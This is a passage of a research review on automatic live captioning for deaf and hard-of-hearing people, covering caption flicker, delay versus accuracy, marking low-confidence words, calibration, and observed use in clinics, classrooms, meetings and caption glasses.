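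Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and Improving Text Stability in Live Captions*, recorded several commercial products captioning the same video in August 2022. Zoom replaced "some" with "get started, because", and Apple's translation app changed "OK thank you so" to "OK so it is 11" and then to "OK so it is is an event". Live translation has a further difficulty because languages order words differently. Arivazhagan and Cherry (2021), in *Stabilizing Live Speech Translation in Google Translate*, explain that this made early versions of Google's live translation keep revising the text.

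To measure flicker, Liu and colleagues used video recordings of the captions. Their software compares the brightness of each frame with that of the one before and ignores small differences, so that gentle fading doesn't count. A mathematical tool called a Fourier transform then separates the remaining changes into low and high frequencies. The score is

flicker = average over all frames of (L + H) / m

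Here L and H are the average strengths of the low-frequency and high-frequency changes, and m is a scaling factor. A score of zero would mean that no visible change was large enough to count.

The score measures how much the picture changes, regardless of meaning. Changing a caption from "The nurse will call at five" to "The nurse will call at nine" alters only a few letters, so it causes little flicker. Moving a whole line down one row causes much more, even if every word stays the same.

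Google's researchers then tested four ways of showing captions on twenty 30-second YouTube clips:

- They showed every version of the text from Google's recognizer.
- They showed provisional text only when its confidence score was above 0.85.
- They used a "stabilized" display, which avoided unnecessary changes to words and line breaks.
- They added smooth scrolling and fading to the stabilized display.

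In all, 123 online workers answered six questions about the captions, covering points such as comfort, distraction and eye fatigue. Three people rated each version of each clip. The smooth, stabilized captions scored significantly better than the raw text on every question except how easily people could follow the video. Waiting for high confidence also improved on the raw text, but the researchers warn that confidence scores vary in reliability and that waiting often delays the captions.

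Clips with more flicker got worse ratings, but the correlations were fairly weak, between 0.29 and 0.36 in absolute value. The researchers did not recruit DHH people specifically or test comprehension. The results show that steadier captions are more pleasant to read, but not that readers understand more or make fewer mistakes.

Making captions steadier could also preserve errors. The stabilized display adds a missing word to the middle of a sentence only if it fits on the existing line. If the recognizer first misses "not" and later adds it, the correction might never appear. Liu and colleagues give a less serious example, in which the stabilized caption keeps a stray "in" that the recognizer had already removed.

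The display also replaces a word only if the new one differs enough in meaning. Before comparing meanings, the software removes very common words, and lists of such words often include both "now" and "not". The software could therefore treat "You should now take the tablets" and "You should not take the tablets" as equivalent and leave the wrong one on the screen. The raw captions would have flickered, but they would have shown the correction.

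More recent experiments on delay leave this question open. Kuhn and colleagues in 2025 and Thompson and colleagues in 2026 tested captions taken from finished transcripts, so viewers did not see a recognizer revise its words. Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing captions from a live recognizer next.

### Does delay matter more than errors?

In the study by Thompson and colleagues, one of the viewers who complained about delay considered up to a second reasonable. Another preferred incomplete captions in time with the speech to better captions that lagged. The case for putting speed first is strongest for people who watch television with the sound on, especially when the captions are many seconds late.

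Delays in current software are much shorter, and adding a little more to improve accuracy often seems worthwhile. In the tests of VibeVoice, about a quarter of a second of extra delay removed nearly two errors a minute at normal speaking speed. The ratings from Thompson and colleagues suggest that this extra delay would lower viewers' ratings by only about 0.05 points out of 7, which few viewers would notice. But it could still matter in the imaginary meeting, where a colleague who could have spoken just before the manager would now start just after.

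In a 2016 MITRE study cited by W3C, users of captioned telephones considered accuracy more important than speed for a successful call. Many people who use these phones can hear some of the call, so the BBC's findings might have suggested that they would care more about delay. Accuracy may matter more to them because phone calls often involve details such as an appointment time or an address, and the other person can wait while the user reads.

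A viewer's purpose may matter for television too. When the BBC showed DHH viewers captions running at almost 260 words a minute, they rated the speed 2.34 out of 5 for enjoyment on a cooking program and 3.40 on the motoring show *Top Gear*. W3C suggests that people watching a cooking program want to catch the ingredients and amounts.

Even without sound, viewers can often tell from a speaker's lips or other people's reactions that captions are late, but they can't notice an error if the caption still makes sense. They therefore probably overrate the harm of delay compared with that of errors. A fairer test would use live conversations, vary both delay and accuracy, and record how often readers missed a chance to speak or acted on something nobody had said.

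An app that shows provisional text quickly and corrects it later gives readers some of the benefits of both speed and accuracy. A patient could answer small talk from the provisional text but wait for the final text before acting on a dose or an appointment time. The app would have to show which words are final, and even final text can be wrong.

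## Experiments on trust and on marking doubtful words

The simplest test of whether people trust captions too much would be to give them faulty captions and see what they do, but experiments of this kind with DHH people are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as how many caption errors hearing people catch, and from tests of the most direct remedy for over-reliance, marking words that have low confidence scores.

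### How many errors people catch

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, asked 36 native German speakers without hearing loss to correct automatic transcripts of three-minute talks as they listened. They worked in a single pass, without replaying the sound, on Whisper transcripts with a word error rate of about 6%. When no doubtful words were marked, they removed only 47% of the errors on average, even though they could hear the talk and had no other task.

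Participants also rated the transcripts 5.9 out of 7 for quality. This is weak evidence of misplaced trust, because a transcript with 94% of its words right probably deserves a good rating, and some participants must have noticed errors that they had no time to fix. The experiment is more useful as a warning about relying on sound to catch errors. A hard-of-hearing person in a conversation hears less than these participants did and is also trying to take part, so they would probably catch fewer errors. The experiment can't show how many errors a deaf reader would find from the text alone.

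Kafle and Huenerfauth's 2016 comprehension test recruited DHH people, but their answers had no consequences for them. *Methods for Evaluation of Imperfect Captioning Tools by Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Users* (Berke, Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018) examined which kinds of question detect differences in caption quality, and whether the same kinds work for DHH readers at different literacy levels. If they don't, researchers could mistake trouble with the question for trouble with the caption.

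### What DHH viewers thought of marked captions

A caption app could use confidence scores to show readers which words are doubtful. *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) tested this with videos of simulated one-to-one business meetings. The captions had a word error rate of 23.2%, much higher than a good recognizer would now produce on clear speech.

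In a pilot study, 21 DHH people compared 12 caption styles. The researchers tried bold, color, font size, underlining, italics and shades of gray, and one style deleted the uncertain words. Some styles marked the words likely to be wrong, and others marked the words likely to be right. In the main study, 107 DHH people compared plain captions with captions that marked uncertain words using italics, underlining or bold yellow text.

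Participants liked the idea of marking doubtful words until they had used it. When they ranked the four versions, 86.4% put plain captions first, and every marked version scored significantly worse. The most common complaint was that the marking was distracting, because participants were trying to read the captions and watch the other person at the same time. Thirteen people objected to the unfamiliar style and preferred the one they knew from television.

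Other research suggests why distraction was such a problem. In *Toward Language Justice*, a study of people who used captions for various disabilities, participants described guessing what someone had said from lip movements, body language and context. *Preferences and Listening Efficiency of Adults With Cochlear Implants During Online Communication* found that these adults understood online speech faster when they had both captions and a view of the speaker, but they reported that switching between the two took mental effort. Marking a doubtful word draws the reader's eyes back to the text, when the speaker's face may be a better clue to the word.

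Participants in the 2017 study also thought the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were identical. Marking may make people distrust good captions. Alternatively, participants may have overestimated the accuracy of the plain captions, in which nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, and the marks may have corrected that impression. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers would have needed to compare participants' estimates of accuracy with the true figure.

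Some participants said the marks made them more aware of errors and helped them understand how the software worked. Berke and colleagues measured preferences in a simulated meeting, and someone reading the dose of a medicine might tolerate more distraction from the marks. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study by Piquard-Kipffer and colleagues (2015) in which marking the words that were probably right improved readers' confidence and comprehension, but they also cite research that found no significant benefit from color-coded text.

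### When the speaker sees the marks too

Marks could also help by showing hearing people when the software may have misheard them. Seita, Albusays and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, studied 12 hearing and 9 DHH people at the National Technical Institute for the Deaf in Rochester, New York. They met in groups of two or three, each with one DHH member, and worked together under three conditions:

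- They had no captioning app and communicated however they liked, for example by lipreading, gesture or writing.
- They used an app that worked like a chat room. Hearing people pressed a button and spoke, their words appeared as text messages, and DHH people typed.
- They used the same app with low-confidence words in underlined italics.

Hearing people spoke louder with either version of the app than without it. The resonances of their vowels also changed, which suggests that they were articulating more carefully. With the marked version, their voices were clearer than without the app, but they also spoke faster. Without the app, they had slowed down when they spoke directly to a DHH colleague. Faster speech may not cause problems for the software, but it could make lipreading harder.

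There is only weak evidence that the marks themselves improved anyone's speech. Voice clarity improved compared with using no app, so talking into a microphone may explain some or all of the gain. Word error rate did not differ significantly between the plain and marked versions. The researchers analyzed how the hearing people spoke, so the analysis can't show whether deaf and hard-of-hearing colleagues understood more.

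In *Notification Designs for Influencing Hearing Speakers' Behaviors During Captioned Conversations*, Seita, Andrew and Huenerfauth (2025) tested notifications that prompt hearing people on captioned video calls to speak more slowly, loudly or clearly.

### Where to set the threshold

To mark doubtful words, an app needs a threshold, a confidence score below which a word gets a mark. Imagine that a pharmacist says, "Dr. Nguyen says fifteen milligrams is not safe with ibuprofen," and the caption reads, "Dr. Win says fifty milligrams is safe with ibuprofen." The recognizer gives the words these invented scores:

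| Dr. | Win | says | fifty | milligrams | is | safe | with | ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The caption has three errors: "Win", "fifty" and the missing "not". The next table shows what happens at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Marked words | Errors marked | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Win | 1 | 0 | 2 |
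| 0.85 | Win, ibuprofen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.94 | Win, ibuprofen, says, fifty | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A low threshold marks only the name, which the patient might have questioned anyway. A threshold high enough to mark the wrong dose also marks two correct words. No threshold would mark the missing "not", because a word that isn't in the caption has no score.

Real scores involve much the same choice. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognizers on the 90 English lecture clips from their 2024 accuracy test and found the threshold for each transcript that best balanced false alarms against missed errors. The table shows averages for six of the recognizers.

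| Recognizer | Best threshold | Marks that fell on real errors | Wrong or added words that got a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | 0.81 | 55% | 59% |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 52% | 56% |
| Rev AI | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
| Whisper | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |
| AssemblyAI | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |
| Google | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |

About half the marks were false alarms, and about half the wrong words had no mark. A live app would probably do worse, because the researchers needed the correct transcript to find the best thresholds and the lectures had fairly good sound.

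These rates can be applied to the ten-minute talk from earlier in the report, which had 1,500 words and 150 errors. If 24 of the errors are missing words, roughly the proportion in the lecture transcripts, the other 126 are wrong or added words, and half of those get a mark.

| Outcome | Number in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Wrong or added words with a mark | 63 |
| Wrong or added words without a mark | 63 |
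| Missing words, which can't have a mark | 24 |
| Correct words with a mark (false alarms) | 63 |

The marks help identify errors. About one word in 12 on the screen is wrong overall, but a marked word has an even chance of being wrong, compared with about one in 22 for unmarked words. However, the reader sees a mark every five seconds, and 87 of the 150 errors are unmarked.

Most of the marks also add little to what the reader can already see. Under the earlier assumptions, three of the talk's errors are invisible. If the software marks half of those, 1.5 of its 126 marks, or about one in 84, point to a misleading error the reader would otherwise miss. The rest fall on correct words or on errors that are harmless or obvious. A reader could reasonably learn to ignore the marks, but would then miss the one on "fifty".

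Kuhn and colleagues found something similar when they gave their hearing participants marked transcripts. With moderate marking, which underlined about 4% of words, participants removed 48% of errors, almost the same share as without marking. With heavier marking, which underlined 13–21% of words, they removed 45%. Participants given moderate marking were more likely to correct marked errors but did no better overall. The marks may have drawn their attention away from other errors, or the software may have marked mainly errors that were easy to spot. About as many people preferred no marking (16) as moderate marking (18), and seven said they ignored the marks after a while.

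### Confident mistakes

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the words are right, so that about 80% of words with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers group words with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its words that are right. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

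Expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide a large error in a small group of words. Suppose 900 words have an average confidence score of 0.95 and 95% of them are right, while another 100 have an average score of 0.6 and only 40% are right. The expected calibration error is (900 × 0 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.02, which looks excellent. The maximum calibration error is 0.2, and it comes from the doubtful words that an app's designers would want to mark.

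Noise makes confidence scores less reliable. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to recordings and counted how often a version of Whisper gave a wrong word, or part of a word, a score of at least 0.7. These confident mistakes made up 5% of the output when the speech was more than 5 decibels louder than the noise, and 11% when it was 5 to 18 decibels quieter. They then trained a small add-on to find and lower suspicious scores, which cut the 11% to 6.6% and the expected calibration error by 58%.

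Good calibration may be of limited help to a reader, because well-calibrated scores don't necessarily separate right words from wrong ones. A recognizer that gave every word a score of 0.9 and got 90% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which words to mark. In the noisiest tests by Huo and colleagues, when the threshold was set so that the percentage of errors missed equaled the percentage of correct words falsely flagged, both rates were 28.8% before calibration and 27.8% after. Calibration can even make marking harder. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), calibrating one recognizer narrowed the gap in scores between right and wrong words. Scores also varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance, so a threshold that suits a calm lecture may not suit an upset caller.

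Scores can be too low as well as too high. Many recognizers keep several candidate sentences and choose the one with the best total score. The winning sentence may include a word that was only the second most likely at that point. Such a word can't have a probability above 0.5, even if the rest of the sentence makes it almost certain, so an app would mark it as doubtful. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, built a tiny add-on that also uses the word's rank and the scores of the words around it. On clear audiobook recordings, it cut the maximum calibration error for words from 17.9% to 8.2%. However, it uses the scores of later words, so in live captions it could fully assess a word only after the speaker had finished the sentence. Jia and Van hamme left words the recognizer had missed out of their experiments because those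 words had no scores.

Hallucinations are a particular concern because invented text is often fluent. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tried to detect them using three values that Whisper computes to check its output, including the average probability of the words. This worked poorly, with an F1 score of 23.6%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations found, and 100% is perfect.) A detector that used signals from inside the model did much better. It found about two-thirds of the hallucinations, and around six in ten of its alarms were right. But it analyzed each whole utterance after Whisper had transcribed it, which is too late for someone who has already read the caption and replied. Jasiński and colleagues also tried detectors based on the text and on large language models. All three kinds missed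 12% of the hallucinations, almost all of them single short words such as "was".

### Leaving a gap or asking again

Software could also replace a doubtful word with a placeholder instead of marking it. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 people the correct text and two transcripts, and asked which transcript was more reliable. One transcript contained recognition errors, and the other had placeholders in place of those errors and a few correct words. From 980 of the participants' judgments, they estimated that a placeholder is about half as bad as a wrong word. Their scoring system gives 1 point for a correct word, −1 for a wrong word and about −0.5 for a placeholder.

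If the software has a probability *p* of being right about a word, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. A gap scores −0.5, so the software should leave one only when *p* is below 0.25. But this scoring treats all words alike. If a wrong dose scored −10, a guess would average 11*p* − 10 points, and the software should leave a gap unless it had at least an 86% chance of being right. A single threshold therefore can't suit both small talk and conversations about prescriptions.

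Replacing low-confidence words barely improved the scores of a small version of Whisper, from 0.860 to 0.865 on clear speech. Training it to produce placeholders worked better (0.881), and the benefit was much larger when the noise was as loud as the speech. After this training, the model also put placeholders where it had missed words, so a reader might at least see a gap where "not" should have been. Huang and colleagues do not report whether any participants were DHH. People who could see the correct text may also have found gaps easier to accept than someone who has to guess what is missing.

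The software could also ask the speaker to repeat the doubtful part, so that the reader doesn't have to interrupt. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that does this during live transcription and can also estimate where words are missing. They tested it on recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with distant microphones. When set so that 70% of its alarms were right, it found 10% to 49% of the errors that a clearer recording would have fixed, depending on the set of recordings. It did better than five other methods on three of the four sets.

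Parashar and colleagues simulated the speakers' replies. When the reply was a close-microphone recording of the same words, the system removed 16% of the word errors in one set of meetings. With a synthetic voice, it removed 23%. Judging by the penalty the researchers assigned to each request, the system would have had to interrupt about five times per minute of speech to achieve this, which few people would tolerate in a meeting. The researchers also warn that the software might interrupt people more often if their accents were rare in its training data.

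### Errors that count against the speaker

Caption errors can also harm the person whose words they distort. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 American online workers one-minute clips of talks by four Indian entrepreneurs. Each participant saw one clip with accurate captions and one with faulty captions from Google Meet, which had the highest error rate of the seven services the researchers tried. The faulty captions had an average word error rate of about 32%. In one, "I left my corporate job" became "I met my pocket job".

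The caption errors affected participants' opinions of the talks, even though the sound was on and the researchers excluded people who failed a check that they were listening. The ratings below are out of 5. "American" and "Indian" refer to the accents of the AI-generated voices that replaced the original sound.

| What participants rated | Accent | Accurate captions | Faulty captions |
|---|---|---|---|
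| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Participants rated the same speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable when the captions were faulty. The speaker's accent made no significant difference, but the experiment was a weak test of accent. Listeners in a preliminary test rated how American the voices sounded, from 0 to 100 (fully American), and the "American" voices averaged only 27, compared with 18 for the Indian ones. Speakers whose accents the software handles badly could still be rated lower in practice, because their captions contain more errors.

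An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that caption errors did not affect opinions of the speaker. Kadoma and colleagues, who did find an effect, suggest that they detected it because they kept each speaker's appearance and delivery the same. They did not find out whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software. Their captions also had an unusually high error rate, so more accurate captions might do less damage.

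The study did not include DHH viewers. Someone reading without sound is less able to tell a speaker's mistakes from the software's, so they might judge the speaker more harshly. DHH people may also be judged more harshly when they speak, because speech recognizers often transcribe deaf speakers poorly. Caption errors could make a deaf employee giving a talk seem less competent, even to colleagues who heard every word.

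## Observed use in clinics, classrooms and meetings

In a live conversation, someone who can't make sense of a caption can ask the speaker to repeat it or write it down, or look at the speaker's face. Experiments with recorded clips leave these responses out. Researchers have studied them by watching people use live captions in mock appointments, lectures and meetings, and by interviewing them afterwards. These studies are small, and few checked what the readers had understood.

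### Ten patients and two medical students

In *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried automatic captions in a patient room at a University of Michigan clinic. They analyzed results from ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, leaving out an eleventh whose recordings were lost in an equipment failure. All ten used hearing aids or cochlear implants and preferred to communicate in spoken English.

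Each participant had mock appointments about back pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Two medical students took turns playing the doctor, wearing surgical masks that muffled their voices and hid their lips. Two iPads, propped against each other in a tent shape on the table, showed captions from Google's speech recognizer to both doctor and patient.

Participants rated the captions after 29 of the appointments. They found the captions not at all distracting in 25 (86%) and easy to watch in 26 (90%). They trusted the captions' accuracy at least "somewhat" in 26 and were satisfied in 22 (76%).

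The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the captions of the mock doctors' speech with transcripts by professional CART captioners. WER ranged from 12.2% to 22.8% for single appointments and from 12.7% to 16.7% for each participant overall. Hughes and colleagues describe this as roughly 10% to 20%, which they say people generally consider acceptable. No participant read the human transcripts during an appointment, so the study can't show whether patients would have been better off with a human captioner.

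Participants' trust in the captions did not closely match the captions' accuracy. The participant whose captions had the most errors (16.7% overall and 22.8% in one appointment) said that she stopped thinking about them after a few lines because "it just worked". She also considered them more accurate than the phone captions she normally used, and they may well have been. Another participant felt confident that she had missed nothing important, although her captions had about one error for every eight words. She may have been right, since most errors are harmless, but she had no transcript to check. The researchers didn't test what participants had understood.

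Accuracy also varied with which student played the doctor. Overall WER was between 12.7% and 13.7% for the five participants who met one student, and between 14.4% and 16.7% for the five who met the other. Two students are too few to show whether the difference came from their voices, their masks or how closely they followed the script, but real patients usually can't choose a doctor whose speech the software transcribes more accurately.

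Every participant said in the final interview that they were satisfied, but they had been satisfied in only 76% of the rated appointments. People may be kinder about a system when summing up their experience for the team that built it. The study also had no appointments without captions, so participants who reported less stress than usual were comparing the mock appointments with their memories of real ones.

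Still, the captions probably did help. One participant said that following a masked doctor would have been extremely difficult without them. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Spehar and colleagues in which captions improved patients' recall of conversations about consent to anesthesia. For patients like these, the usual alternative is no support at all. Hospitals have procedures for booking sign language interpreters, but they are less likely to offer captions or listening devices to people with hearing loss who speak. Pragt and colleagues tested caption apps partly because people who had suddenly gone deaf were already using them during appointments at the team's clinic.

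### Drug names, "none" and "uh-uh"

Google's recognizer tended to get medical terms wrong in the mock appointments, but Hughes and colleagues did not count those errors separately. More detailed evidence comes from *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), which reviews 32 studies from 2008 to 2025 of software that writes medical records. The software turned doctors' dictation or conversations with patients into notes, and did not caption speech for patients. The last column of the table below gives imagined consequences for someone reading similar errors in captions.

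| Words spoken | Errors in the studies | Possible effect on a caption reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Metoprolol succinate", a heart drug | The software almost never got the name right | The patient can't match the caption to the label on the bottle |
| "None" | Became "one" in radiology reports | "We found none" becomes "We found one" |
| "Left" and "right" | Swapped in radiology reports | The patient prepares for treatment on the wrong side |
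| "Mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) | Google's and Amazon's systems dropped or distorted more than 90% | The patient misses an answer or reads the opposite one |
| Words about depression | The software missed about one in five | A deaf therapist misses a warning sign |

"Left" and "right" sound very different, so the radiologist may have made some of those errors. The others are easier to attribute to the software, because the words are rare, short or hard to hear.

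"Uh-uh" is a particular problem because it can be a complete answer. If a patient asks, "Should I keep taking these?" and the doctor replies, "Uh-uh," a caption that drops the reply leaves the question unanswered, and one that reads "uh-huh" reverses the advice. A patient looking at the screen might also miss a shake of the doctor's head. The same error could mislead a deaf doctor who asks a hearing patient about chest pain.

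Doctors can proofread their notes, but they don't catch every error. In an emergency department study that Atiku and colleagues cite, 71% of notes made with speech recognition had at least one error, and 15% had an error that could affect a patient's safety. Independent checks also found more errors than the doctors had noticed. Those doctors could hear, had usually spoken the words themselves and could reread the text. A patient who sees a caption for a few seconds would probably notice fewer errors.

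These error rates are probably too high for current software because some of the studies are many years old. They are more useful for identifying words to check than for estimating how often captions get those words wrong today.

### What US law asks of a hospital

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf and hard-of-hearing patients. The kind of help a hospital must provide under the federal regulations depends on how the patient normally communicates and on the nature, length, complexity and context of the conversation. The law therefore neither approves nor forbids automatic captions in general, but a hospital that offers them must make sure they work for the particular patient.

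A captioning app might be enough for booking a follow-up appointment but not for discussing the risks of an operation. For a patient who signs and finds written English difficult, it might not be enough for either. A patient's trust in the captions does not establish that the app is adequate.

*Reframing Our Health Care System for Patients With Hearing Loss* recommends that clinics keep personal amplifiers, which make speech louder and reduce background noise, for patients who ask for them. A patient with some hearing can also use an amplifier to help check captions that seem wrong. A few participants in the Michigan study raised concerns about privacy, including who would have access to the transcripts.

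### Captions beside an interpreter

In 2018, the National Technical Institute for the Deaf in Rochester had about 1,500 deaf and hard-of-hearing students, 140 full-time interpreters and 50 captionists, who used C-Print software to type lectures in real time. The institute still couldn't meet growing demand, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft AI Gives Deaf RIT Students Auto-Captioning Boost in Lecture Presentations* (2018).

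The institute tried adding automatic captions to biology and statistics classes that already had interpreters and human captioners. Butler, Trager and Behm (2019), in *Exploration of Automatic Speech Recognition for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Students*, collected questionnaires from 26 students and interviewed eight of them. The Microsoft software, adapted with course glossaries and earlier transcripts, was 85–90% accurate. Its captions appeared beside the lecturer's slides and on students' own devices.

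Students used the captions to catch what they had missed from the interpreter and to review the class later. The captions also gave them the lecturer's actual words, whereas interpreters convey the meaning in another language. Three students who signed found captions less tiring than watching an interpreter continuously.

Butler and colleagues interviewed eight students, and seven said inaccuracy was the main problem. The researchers also showed students passages with different error rates and asked which they would accept.

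| Accuracy of the passage | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 96% |
| 85–89% | 69% |
| 80–84% | 33% |
| Below 80% | 28% |

With a few more errors, the captions in these classes would have lost much of their support. Students' opinions also depended on what other services they had. At the current accuracy, 21 of 26 would accept the captions as an extra service, and 16 of 25 would accept them as their only service. Yet only ten students were even somewhat confident in the captions. Some of the 16 who would accept captions alone may have been thinking of classes where they would otherwise have no service.

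In a biology lecture, automatic captions showed "mitosis" as "my toast" and "meiosis" as "my hostess". Readers who know the subject can often correct such noticeable errors, but a student new to cell division may not know the right words and may need the captions to learn them.

A course glossary reduces these errors, but it might occasionally replace them with less obvious ones. A recognizer that knows both terms could write "meiosis" for "mitosis", which would look normal in a biology lecture. Mitosis produces two cells and meiosis produces four, so the student could learn the wrong fact. An interpreter, the slides or a textbook might reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to keep using them alongside captions.

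Colleges may be tempted to replace human services with automatic captions, and McDonnell (2024) warns of this threat in *Understanding, Designing, and Theorizing Collective Access Approaches to Captioning-Mediated Communication*. Human captioners are also scarce, and the main US professional body reported only 243 newly certified people in 2023. The Rochester study can't justify replacing human services, because every student in those classes also had human help.

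### How groups adapt to captions

Participants' relationships and habits affect captioned meetings, as does the software. In *Easier or Harder, Depending on Who the Hearing Person Is* (2023), McDonnell and colleagues met four established groups three times each over Zoom in 2021 and 2022. The groups had ten deaf or hard-of-hearing members and seven hearing members in all. They played Twenty Questions with automatic captions, discussed how they normally communicated and designed features they would like.

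The groups had very different habits:

- Four cousins, one of them hard of hearing, had never discussed any rules. The hard-of-hearing cousin understood the others well and used captions mainly when the sound was poor.
- Six colleagues who worked on technology for DHH people had explicit rules about taking turns and watching for caption errors, which they taught to visitors.
- Three friends from the Deaf community didn't need to state any rules, because the one hearing friend had grown up with Deaf parents.
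- Three Deaf friends who mainly signed, joined by one member's mother, treated captions as a backup. One of them also used captions to check that an interpreter was correctly voicing what she signed.

The second group's hearing moderator had learned to notice when a colleague looked confused while reading the captions, and would then check them for errors herself. This spared the colleague from having to interrupt, but it worked only because the two knew each other well and the error was confusing enough to show on the colleague's face. The moderator can miss a believable error, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", because a reader who accepts it doesn't look confused.

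Most hearing participants did not normally look at captions. DHH participants described obvious mistakes, such as "satan administrator" for "site administrator", and said that hearing people rarely noticed or tried to fix them. A hearing colleague therefore may not catch a mistake. The hearing friend with Deaf parents did watch for errors, but found it mentally demanding and was unsure whether to correct them himself or let his friends decide.

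Participants thought that correcting captions during a conversation would be too much work, though researchers have since tested tools for this. They preferred a button for anonymously alerting the group to a confusing caption. The alert would have to show the caption, because the speaker might have said the word ten seconds before someone pressed the button. The button could help shy people report errors they notice, but it wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices.

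Captions can also fail by leaving people out of a conversation, and error scores don't measure what those people would have said. A Deaf participant expected that she would "just fade away" in a game with ten hearing people who talked over each other. A colleague with hearing loss said that neither software nor a human captioner can keep up when people talk at once, and that she withdraws or walks away.

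These groups were probably much better at communicating than most. Their members got along well enough to attend three research sessions, and one group worked in the field. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (McDonnell, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also found that the usefulness of captions depended heavily on the group, but it relied on individual interviews with 15 DHH people and did not observe their conversations. Neither study measured how often readers misunderstood something.

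### Caption glasses

Caption glasses hide the text from everyone but the wearer, so the speaker can't see a mistake.

Rhodin, Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of augmented reality glasses for the assistive communication support*, tested four pairs of glasses in a soundproof booth, using standard German hearing tests and one volunteer with normal hearing. The single words in the table were played at 65 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation. The last column shows how much louder than the noise the speech had to be, normally for half the words in this test to be correct, so lower is better.

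| Glasses | One-syllable words | Sentences in quiet | Sentences in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Realities G1 | 45% | 99% | +3.5 dB |
| Epson Moverio BT-40 | 45% | 97% | +2.3 dB |
| Meizu MYVU | 20% | 100% | +2.0 dB |
| XREAL Air | 25% | 77% | +1.7 dB |

Three of the four pairs of captioning glasses got nearly every word right in sentences spoken in quiet surroundings, but none got half of the isolated one-syllable words right. A single word gives the recognizer no context. Wearers may therefore follow a long explanation but miss a one-word answer such as "left" or "none".

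The Epson and XREAL glasses ran the same version of Google's captioning software, yet their scores in quiet differed by 20 percentage points on both tests. The microphones or their positions may explain the gap, but it could also be chance because only one volunteer took part. The results may not apply to glasses released in 2026, such as RayNeo's.

Laboratory scores also don't measure how a wearer copes with text in front of their eyes. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), 24 Sinhala-speaking pupils at a school for the deaf tried four caption positions around the speaker. They rated each position for comprehension, reading speed and comfort, so this part of the research again relied on their own impressions.

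In *Towards Improving Real-Time Head-Worn Display Caption Mediated Conversations with Speaker Feedback*, Kang, Layton and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the speaker can see the captions too. Twenty hearing people pretended to renew a driver's license. The clerk was a hearing researcher who acted as a deaf person and wrote down only what appeared on her caption glasses. Each participant did the task twice with different details, once with the captions also visible on a phone and once without.

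When participants could see the captions, the completed forms had 1.15 fewer mistakes on average. Participants corrected themselves about three more times per form, and the clerk asked for about two fewer repetitions. The task took half a minute longer, at about seven minutes, and participants found it more demanding. Seven of them preferred not to see the captions.

Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of empathy, since a deaf person has to make that effort in every captioned conversation. But several participants complained that reading the captions stopped them from making eye contact, which also matters to a deaf person who relies on faces. A speaker might do better to look at the screen only when giving a name or number.

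The experiment used ToozKit, an open-source captioning program. No deaf or hard-of-hearing person wore the glasses, and they sometimes stopped mid-transcription. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, notes that the paper introducing ToozKit left systematic user testing for later.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

The simplest way to recover missed speech is to ask the speaker to repeat it, but this can be hard when the speaker has more authority. *Emergency department patient‐centred care perspectives from deaf and hard‐of‐hearing patients* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing patients who spoke English described asking staff to face them, remove their masks or repeat something. Staff generally cooperated, but some patients stopped asking if they had to make the same request several times. One felt it was impolite to keep asking people who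 were important and knew what they were doing. A doctor who hears no further questions may conclude that the patient has understood.

Repeating a word may also fail if the recognizer doesn't know it. A drug's name, for example, may come out wrong again however clearly the doctor says it. Spelling or writing the word is more reliable because neither requires the recognizer to know it. Some participants in the license experiment spelled words out, and one used the code words that pilots use for letters.

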